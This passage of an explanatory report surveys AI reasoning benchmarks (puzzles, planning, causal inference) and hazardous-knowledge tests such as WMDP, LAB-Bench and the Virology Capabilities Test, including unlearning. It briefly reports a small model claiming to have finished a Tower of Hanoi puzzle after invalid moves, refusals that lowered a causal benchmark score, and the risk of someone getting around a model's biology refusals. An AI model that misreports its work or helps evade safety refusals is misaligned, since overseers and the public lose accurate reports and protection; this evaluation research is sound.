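Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, a much harder problem, although the grader accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised Apple paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

In his last test, he asked four models to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. They did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Both sides have a point. Writing the program shows that a model knows or remembers the method, while listing the moves shows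 whether it can apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake.

The Apple team's experiment with supplied algorithms is also weaker evidence than it seems. For Tower of Hanoi, they provided the standard recursive method, which the models probably already knew. For Checker Jumping, they supplied a search that tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to do the search, so the experiment didn't test whether models can carry out prescribed steps.

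### How small errors ruin long answers

Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on even-numbered turns only one legal move doesn't involve that disk. A solver only has to know which disks are on top and apply this rule, but a ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves. If the solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting every move right is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

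| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver with a constant error rate per move goes from mostly succeeding to almost always failing within a few disks. A sudden drop in success rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning.

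A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Apple results, though. Near-perfect scores with five disks imply an error rate well below 1% per move, while a first mistake around move 100 implies about 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. At a constant rate, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake comes, so the model must have become less accurate per move on larger puzzles. In River Crossing with three pairs, the first mistake came around move four. Errors have little chance to accumulate in so few moves, so failure to find a plan is more likely to be the cause.

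Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models they tested got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best in their first experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty lay in combining the two while keeping the total up to date.

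Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the model made later, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models without reasoning were still susceptible, but the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were not. That result concerns mistakes in earlier turns and may not apply to mistakes within one long response, such as a list of Tower of Hanoi moves.

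If accuracy per step is constant at p and nothing gets corrected, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

The formula gives a model an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. When the researchers put many words into a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Sums are a lenient test, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the position before it.

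*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a case of a model failing to track the position. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to move seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its moves were correct through move 22, but it then put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It made invalid moves for another 40 steps and reported at move 63 that it had finished.

Checking each step can almost eliminate such errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system gives each move to a fresh call of the model, which sees only what it needs for that step. It samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, and discards responses with warning signs such as faulty formatting. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with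 probability

pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, requiring a three-vote lead before accepting an answer gives about a 34% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and requiring a four-vote lead gives 99%. Small models without reasoning were good enough. The researchers had defined the steps in advance, so the result shows that voting can fix unreliable execution, but not whether the models could have planned the task. Voting fails when a model consistently prefers the same wrong answer.

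### Shortest plans in Blocks World

In April 2026, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan and not just a valid one. In their main sets of problems, the goal is a single tower made from blocks that are buried in separate towers. Each block lying on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two actions. Each goal block except the bottom one then takes two more. The shortest plan therefore has

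2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

actions. The researchers varied the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks. They also rewrote each problem as an abstract graph, so that words such as "stack" and "table" gave no help.

In the set that increases the number of goal blocks from 4 to 220, the model solved about 58% of the problems, including some with more than 100 goal blocks. Bohnet and colleagues write that its plans follow the theoretical minimum almost perfectly, but they also report that it solved only 21% of the problems optimally, little more than a third of those it solved. Many of its other valid plans may have been only a few actions too long, which would hardly show on a chart. In the graph version, failures began at around 90 goal blocks and became consistent after 150.

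These problems avoid the deadlocks between blocks that make shortest plans hard to find in general. Once the solver knows which tower a block is in, the right move for that block is obvious. With two goal blocks in each tower, the model's success rate stayed at about 58%, but it solved only 10% of the problems optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model had apparently learned a good method for the simple arrangement and used a cruder one when that method no longer applied.

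The comparison with classical planners also gives the model an advantage. The planner that guarantees the shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each, while Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners 30 minutes. A short program written for these particular problems would solve them all.

Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, regardless of problem size. Most of its failures were among its longest responses. This is the opposite of what the Apple team saw, and it is consistent with a model working through the plan one step at a time until it makes an error or reaches its token limit.

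### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) reduces the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player, a box and a goal. The player has to push the box to the other end, and the only solution is to repeat the same move the right number of times. The set has 80 maps, with corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations. Three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini (called GPT-5 in the description of the set-up), each had eight attempts per map. The list of moves had to be exactly right.

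All three did reasonably well on short corridors, declined steadily beyond about 25 moves and almost always failed on the longest. Their reasoning grew longer with the corridor and did not shrink near the point of failure. On long corridors, they often repeated the same thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit. Together with the Blocks World results, this suggests that the drop in reasoning length reported by the Apple team is specific to certain models on certain puzzles.

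Monti and colleagues trace most of the errors to miscounting the squares, yet they take the decline as a sign of a basic limit on planning ahead. A person who miscounts a row of 60 identical characters hasn't failed to plan. Stronger models also go well past 25 moves when the task is less monotonous. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, they produced valid plans of several hundred steps.

The most useful result came from a version of LLM-Modulo in which GPT-5-mini described the map in PDDL and a classical planner then solved it. This improved accuracy only modestly. Just seven descriptions in 320 runs contained syntax errors, but many of the others gave a corridor the wrong length, and the planner returned a perfect plan for the incorrect map. A critic can't catch this kind of error because it checks the plan only against the description it receives.

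### Do puzzles predict long real tasks?

The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

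Puzzle scores and time horizons have both risen quickly since early 2025, but a model's performance on one is a poor predictor of its performance on the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in METR's original study of March 2025, at just under an hour. The same model usually failed Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which a person who knows the rule could finish in about 13 minutes at three seconds per move.

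One wrong move invalidates a list of moves, while a programmer can run the code, read the error message and fix the problem. Suppose a solver makes a mistake on 1% of moves but notices and repairs 99% of those mistakes. Its effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and its chance of solving the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi rises from almost zero to 90%. Puzzle tests that require the whole answer at once, without tools or feedback, give a model no outside help in catching its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary for long real-world tasks, but that claim may be too strong when a model can use a program for the repetitive steps.

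A time horizon also has limits as a measure, because the model fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. For work where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, the flawless execution that puzzles require may be a more relevant standard.

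In puzzles, the solver also has all the information it needs. *Search, Fail, Recover* describes a task where it does not. The model has to find its way through a network but sees only the exits from its current position, so a reasonable choice may prove to be a dead end several moves later. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on correct routes alone, and then on data that also included failed attempts and the right point to return to. The second kind of training raised the share of solved networks by 73 percentage points. In Blocks World, where the solver sees everything from the start, a similar change added only 13 points, though with different training data. For these small models at least, learning from correct solutions did not teach them how to recover from a wrong turn.

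Most real assignments begin with an unclear goal. A PDDL file lists which facts must be true at the end, whereas someone planning a holiday may not know whether they care more about the price or the hotel until they see the options. Kambhampati and colleagues give users a role in LLM-Modulo partly for this reason. METR's tasks with checkable answers are closer to ordinary work than Tower of Hanoi is, but someone still had to decide beforehand what counted as correct.

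## Causal reasoning: association, intervention and counterfactuals

A planning problem comes with a complete list of what each action does. Doctors, economists and most scientists have no such list, and much of their work is finding out what an action would do. Older benchmarks of causal reasoning mostly test whether a model knows causal facts or can do the calculations, and the best models now score well on both. Some newer benchmarks make the model design its own experiments, and even the best models fail at these more often than they succeed.

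### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. For two kidney stone treatments, A and B, they could be:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Association | What share of the patients who received A recovered? |
| Intervention | What share would recover if every patient received A? |
| Counterfactual | B failed for this patient. Would A have worked? |

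An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, rather than observing that X has that value. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) defines association, intervention and counterfactuals with a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable. Each equation calculates the variable's value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. An intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual also keeps every disturbance as it was, so it can describe, for example, the same patient under a different treatment.

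### Simpson's paradox in kidney stones

A 1986 study by Charig and colleagues gives these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large kidney stones, but B did better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because doctors used A mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat, and B mostly for small ones.

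To estimate what would happen if everyone received the same treatment, an analyst weights each stone size by its share among all patients. With X for treatment, Y for the outcome and Z for stone size, the adjustment formula is

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, which gives

A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

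B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

So A would succeed for about 83% of patients and B for about 78%, while the raw totals give about 78% for A and 83% for B. The raw totals use P(Z = z | X = x) in place of P(Z = z), so they weight each stone size by its share among the patients who received that treatment.

The formula is right only if stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no unrecorded factor influenced both. Suppose the doctors had measured the stones after treatment began, and the treatment had changed their size. Size would then be part of how the treatment works, so the raw totals would be the right comparison and the same table would favour B. To choose between these readings, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If doctors had also considered each patient's general health without recording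 it, the analyst could not calculate the effect from the table, and researchers would call it non-identifiable.

Counterfactuals need even stronger assumptions. Suppose the success rates for small stones are unbiased. B fails for 13.3% of patients with small stones. The share for whom A works and B fails could be from 6.4% to 13.3%, depending on how many patients both treatments would help. If B failed for a patient with a small stone, the chance that A would have worked is therefore between 48% and 100%. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range much, because it still wouldn't show how one patient responds to both treatments.

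### Calculating, discovering and experimenting

The kidney stone calculation started from a known graph. Researchers often want to find the graph itself, and they have to infer it from data, background knowledge or both. If the data fit several graphs, they need an experiment to distinguish them.

The best-known benchmarks cover only part of causal reasoning. CLadder tests whether a model can calculate answers from a given causal graph. Corr2Cause tests whether it can work out what the graph must look like from stated correlations. In cause-effect pair tests, the model also makes judgments about the graph, but from the names of the variables. None of the three lets the model choose an experiment.

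### Cause and effect from names

In a pair test, the model sees the names of two variables and says which one causes the other. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that the model receives no measurements. In a variant from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the model reads that lava flowed from a volcano and picks the more likely cause or effect from two options.

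The standard set for testing whether a program can infer causal direction is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The set includes measurements so that statistical programs can try to infer which variable causes the other. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models only the variables' names and reported that GPT-4 was right about 97% of the time. That score leaves the test little room to measure further progress.

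*Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares how much variable names and data help a model identify causal relations. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.69 across nine datasets with all the information available and 0.70 without the data. With the data but without background knowledge, it averaged 0.24, about the same as random guessing. The model apparently relied on what it knew about the variables and got almost nothing from the data.

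### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that a language model can answer causal questions correctly without inferring anything. They start from a theorem that observations cannot determine causal effects without causal assumptions. Training text can supply more than observations, because much of it states causal facts that people have already established. For example, someone measured temperatures at different altitudes, and Wikipedia now reports that higher places are colder. A model can learn which words go together in such statements and repeat the fact. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains every correct causal answer a language model gives.

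They also criticise the Tübingen pairs. The dataset's creators do not guarantee that all the answers are right, and one of the 108 pairs is the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. High accuracy on such items is poor evidence of causal understanding.

Invented variables offer a simple test of the conjecture, because the model has no facts about them to repeat. Zečević and colleagues gave models short causal chains and asked whether one thing in the chain caused another. Some chains used made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six invented-word questions right, which fits the conjecture. GPT-4 got all six right, and its only two mistakes were on the nine questions about real things. Zečević and colleagues attribute such mistakes to GPT-4's use of outside information. Six easy questions are weak evidence, but GPT-4's results suggest that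 not every correct answer is a remembered fact.

People rely on remembered causal facts too. Zečević and colleagues concede that someone asked about altitude and temperature recalls the answer rather than consulting measurements. A doctor knows what most drugs do from reading about other people's trials. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) add that a new scientific study usually combines familiar variables with unfamiliar ones. A model that only recalls could still draw the familiar part of the causal graph and save a scientist time.

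To see how far recall goes on new science, they compared old graphs with ones from recent papers. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision P (the share of proposed links that are right) and recall R (the share of true links found):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A method that relied on a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, a small textbook graph, and 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease published after the model's training data ended. Memorization probably helped with the older graphs, since models such as GPT-4 could list all the variables in three of six standard graphs when given only the graph's name.

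Memory explains only part of the drop, because the Alzheimer's graph is also a less certain answer key. It contains the links that at least two of five experts had proposed, and the experts often disagreed. Using the model's graph as a starting point for a standard statistical method raised the score to 0.67, higher than the model or the method achieved alone. This supports using a model's causal knowledge as a first draft to check against data.

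### CLadder: calculation in everyday or nonsense words

CLadder (2023) puts everything the model needs into the question. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how a program starts with a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, calculates the answer to a query and uses templates to turn the problem into ordinary language. A kidney stone version would state that stone size affects both treatment and recovery, give the probabilities, and ask whether treatment A makes recovery more likely. CLadder has ten types of query across Pearl's three levels, and all the answers are yes or no. Some sets use nonsense words and others contradict common sense, so world knowledge is useless or misleading in them. This resembles the use of obfuscated domains in planning benchmarks.

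In the original tests, OpenAI's older models did only slightly better than guessing. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program:

| Solver | All questions | Average treatment effect | Deterministic counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 74.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% |
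| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 also scored 94.1% on CLadder's published set of non-commonsense questions and 95.2% on the set that contradicts common sense. A model that only parroted facts about the world would do badly on questions that reverse those facts, so the original parrot argument fails here.

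Clarke and colleagues suspect a different kind of repetition, in the patterns that questions share. The random forest in the table, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, got 87% right using only surface features, such as question length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities. In many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities is enough. For one type of query, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if X affects Y or if X does *not* affect Y. Copies of CLadder have been public for years, so models may have learned these patterns in training. Generating new questions doesn't prevent this kind of contamination, because the new questions contain the same patterns.

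The researchers also removed information that the calculation requires. Without the graph and the background description, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The remaining probabilities hint at the graph, however, which weakens this evidence. For example, a question that lists recovery rates for each combination of treatment and stone size reveals much of the structure. Removing the probabilities is a better test, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. One type of query doesn't depend on the numbers, but it makes up only 4% of the questions and would put a perfect reasoner only about two points above chance, so the models must have been using some shortcuts.

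The last column of the table is evidence that shortcuts don't fully explain the models' scores. It covers deterministic counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened under fixed rules. The random forest did no better than chance on them, while GPT-5.5 scored 94% with reasoning and 70% without. The patterns the random forest found can't explain this result. The gain from reasoning also suggests that GPT-5.5 was calculating, because writing out intermediate steps should help a calculation more than a memorised association. Even if a model learned the formulas from textbooks, as statisticians do, applying them correctly to new numbers is a real ability.

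CLadder is close to saturated, and some of the remaining errors may be in its answer key. On questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, three reasoning set-ups all scored between 88% and 89%, while the random forest scored 99%. For some of these questions, the models may be using a different calculation from the program that generated the answer key.

Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2% (guessing would score 50%), but the random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. Oddly, though, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and a problem with the prompts or the answer key could produce the same pattern. The result needs to be replicated before it can support a strong conclusion.

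### Corr2Cause: from correlations to causes

Corr2Cause instead tests whether a model can judge if a causal claim follows from a pattern of correlations. To build it, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, listed the possible causal graphs for two to six variables. They worked out which variables would be correlated and which independent in each graph, then grouped the graphs that imply the same pattern. Each question describes a pattern and makes a causal claim, which is valid only if it holds for every graph that implies that pattern.

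Suppose A and C are correlated but become independent once we hold B fixed. A may cause B, which causes C, or C may cause B, which causes A, or B may cause both A and C. "A directly causes B" is therefore not a valid conclusion. If instead A and C are independent and each is correlated with B, the only graph that fits is one in which A and C both cause B, so the conclusion is valid.

About 85% of the test claims are invalid, so a model could get 85% accuracy by rejecting every claim. Jin and colleagues therefore used F1, which gives that strategy a score of 0. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, and random guessing scored 20. The best fine-tuned model scored 95 but fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims. A fine-tuned GPT-3 dropped from 86 to 47 when they only renamed the variables, using Z, Y and X in place of A, B and C.

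In the later paper *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) improved five models' results by prompting them through the PC algorithm one step at a time. The gains persisted when the variables were renamed. The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or when other variables are held fixed. It then looks for variables that must be common effects, such as B in the second example, and points the arrows towards them. Further rules settle the direction of some other arrows.

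Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, did the same with reasoning models:

| Model | F1, all steps in one prompt | F1, a separate prompt for each stage |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 80 |

These 2025 models had not saturated the test, though current ones may do better. Both kinds of prompt described the algorithm, so the scores measure how well the models carry out a known procedure, not whether they would have thought of it. The gain from separate prompts suggests that much of the difficulty was in carrying out the steps, as it was in Tower of Hanoi.

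Corr2Cause is also easier than finding a causal graph from real data. Its questions include exactly which variables are independent and the assumption that there are no hidden variables. A scientist has to estimate independence from a limited sample and usually can't rule out hidden causes.

### Fresh data and questions without an answer

CausalDS is closer to a data analyst's job. Its generator creates a new causal model, a table of data and a story about, say, irrigation subsidies and soil erosion. The model being tested can write and run code. Tasks cover all three of Pearl's levels. Some have no identifiable answer, and the model should decline to answer those.

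Every model that Leban and colleagues tested could recover the graph from the story almost perfectly, so that part is saturated. Deciding whether the graph permits an answer is not. The pass rates below combine tasks that have a single correct answer with those where either the model declined or should have done so:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
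| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam, while the hard exam left out scenes that had triggered refusals. Scores on the realistic exam also come from only about 35 tasks per run. Even so, GPT-5.5 scored 69% on the hard exam, far below its 94.7% on CLadder.

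The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because an instrument was available. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment, as a subsidy might affect erosion only by encouraging irrigation. If hidden soil properties influence both irrigation and erosion, the subsidy can't be used to identify irrigation's average effect on erosion without further assumptions, for instance that the effect is the same everywhere. Some models answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly but declined to answer only about half of the others. They were also overconfident in their 95% ranges for average effects, which contained the true value less than 95% of the time, mostly because the ranges were too narrow.

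### Choosing the experiment

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests the step that the older benchmarks leave out. In the main part, the model is given a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. It can change about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. Some controls relieve a symptom without fixing the cause, and in some systems one control improves the reported outcome but not the true one. To pass, the model must explain the mechanism and recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

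GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4%, although it got 96% on simpler questions in the same benchmark that specified what to compare. How well a model answers causal questions posed by someone else is evidently a poor guide to whether it can investigate for itself. The exact percentages are uncertain, since there were only 54 systems and GPT-6.1 Sol's results ranged from 22% to 43% over three runs.

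The experiment records show that the two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in almost 90% of the systems, but tried a dose or combination that worked in only about half. Models that found a working fix nearly always recommended it. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of evidence, because the models saw only their latest result and their own notes. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could see the full history.

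A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, though it was poor at explaining the mechanism. Neither could rely on knowledge of the field, because Chen and colleagues had assigned each control's causal role at random. ACED is therefore a good test of experimental skill, but it probably understates how useful a model would be in a real greenhouse, where what the model has read about plants would usually be true.

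## Tests of hazardous knowledge: WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test

A model's knowledge of biology can help a student or a vaccine researcher, and it might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. AI developers therefore include biology tests in their safety assessments. The most common public tests are WMDP, a set of textbook-like questions; LAB-Bench, a set of research tasks; and the Virology Capabilities Test, which is mostly about fixing failed experiments. High scores are good evidence that a model can supply specialist knowledge, but much weaker evidence that an untrained person could use that knowledge.

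### Why developers test for dangerous knowledge

Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon. If a model supplied it, more people could try. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports that warnings about this risk prompted several AI companies to test their models on biological tasks. Evaluators can't test the danger directly by letting people try to build a weapon, so they measure proxies for it.

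Benchmarks are one way to test AI models for hazardous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes them from red-team exercises, in which experts try to draw harmful information out of a model, and from controlled studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. A controlled study comes closest to measuring whether a model would help someone cause harm, but it needs participants and can take months. A benchmark can be run automatically on every new model, and its scores can be compared across models.

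Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model without the relevant biological knowledge can't teach it to anyone, unless it can look it up. A high score doesn't show that the model can combine the facts into a working procedure or explain them to a beginner.

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, ran its test on human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions but outscored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on those it did answer. If refusals counted as wrong answers, such a model would get a low score, but someone who got around the refusals could still use its knowledge.

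### WMDP: textbook questions and removable knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as a public test because developers kept most of their own evaluations private. A public test can't contain dangerous details, so academics and consultants wrote four-option questions about neighbouring knowledge, such as the background someone would need before learning anything dangerous. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether a question was too sensitive to publish.

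The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues also designed WMDP for research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Their own method trains the model on two kinds of text at once and minimises

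L = L_forget + αL_retain

The first term pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a state meant to represent a novice's ignorance. The second term keeps its activity on ordinary text close to what it was before, and α sets the weight of this second term. A successful method should lower WMDP scores to the 25% expected from guessing and leave other scores unchanged.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the WMDP biology questions, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. After the standard correction for guessing, its biology score dropped from 54% to about 6%. The method was less precise than the MMLU total suggests, because the model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, which doctors and students also need.

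Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions were a fair proxy by testing models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about the same on these as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning.

One weakness is that the answer options can give away the correct answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, identified 405 biology questions (32%) that three models all answered correctly without seeing the question. If the models had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

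A model that got all 405 questions right from the options alone and guessed at random on the rest would score 0.318 + 0.682 × 0.25, or 49%. Some of the 405 may still require knowledge, since a model with enough knowledge can recognise the only true statement among four. But a score of 49% after unlearning could mean that very little knowledge remains, so the study recommends using the other 868 questions.

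WMDP most closely measures a model's ability to recognise specialist facts connected with weapons. Like MMLU, it doesn't test whether the model would state those facts without seeing them listed as answer options.

### LAB-Bench: research tasks and planted errors

The research lab FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in 2024 to test AI models on routine biology research tasks. Models had to find a result in a paper, read a figure, search a database, work with DNA sequences, or plan how to join pieces of DNA. Most of these tasks have no particular connection to weapons.

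The ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench tests troubleshooting. An expert introduces an error into a published laboratory protocol, for example by changing the temperature of one step. The question describes the disappointing result, and the model has to identify the change that would explain it.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) concede in *LABBench2* that the original LAB-Bench made things easy for models by using multiple choice throughout, putting DNA sequences directly in the prompt, and showing the relevant figure without the paper around it. Models have since come close to the maximum score on several parts. They have also passed the human score on the DNA-joining problems, though the original study warned that this human score was rough.

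The successor to LAB-Bench has about 1,900 tasks, mostly without answer options. Where a task has many valid solutions, software checks the proposed one by simulating the experiment. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. They read a figure well when given it directly, but did worse when they had to find it in a full paper, and worse again when they had to find the paper too. They did very badly on tasks that required retrieving a particular DNA sequence from a database, even with search tools.

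So the high LAB-Bench scores came partly from help built into the test. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the new version still leaves out bench work, unclear goals, and projects that go through many rounds over days or weeks. Its troubleshooting questions also tell the model to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes. That makes grading easier, but a failed experiment often has several faults.

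### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with images, about practical work with viruses. Most are about experiments that have gone wrong. The test covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but excludes openly hazardous material and general molecular biology.

The question writers drew on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. They also tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the web. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they succeeded. Novices with web access but no AI had up to 90 minutes per question and scored 5.1%. The sample was small (ten people and 60 of the questions), but such a low score leaves little doubt that novices could rarely find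 the answers online.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the solver must select every correct one and no others. A partly correct selection gets no credit. Someone who tosses a coin for each of n statements answers correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. Random guessing therefore scores far below the 25% expected on WMDP.

### What an expert score of 22.1% means

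Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on the VCT, even though they answered only questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

The scoring rule explains much of the result. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting a question with n statements completely right is qⁿ. With six statements, a score of 22.1% corresponds to

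q = 0.221^(1/6) ≈ 0.78

An expert who is right about 78% of the individual statements would therefore fail nearly four questions in five. Mistakes probably cluster on the hardest questions, which would make the true accuracy on single statements somewhat lower. The 22.1% can't be compared with the 65% that specialists scored on GPQA, where they only had to choose the correct option out of four.

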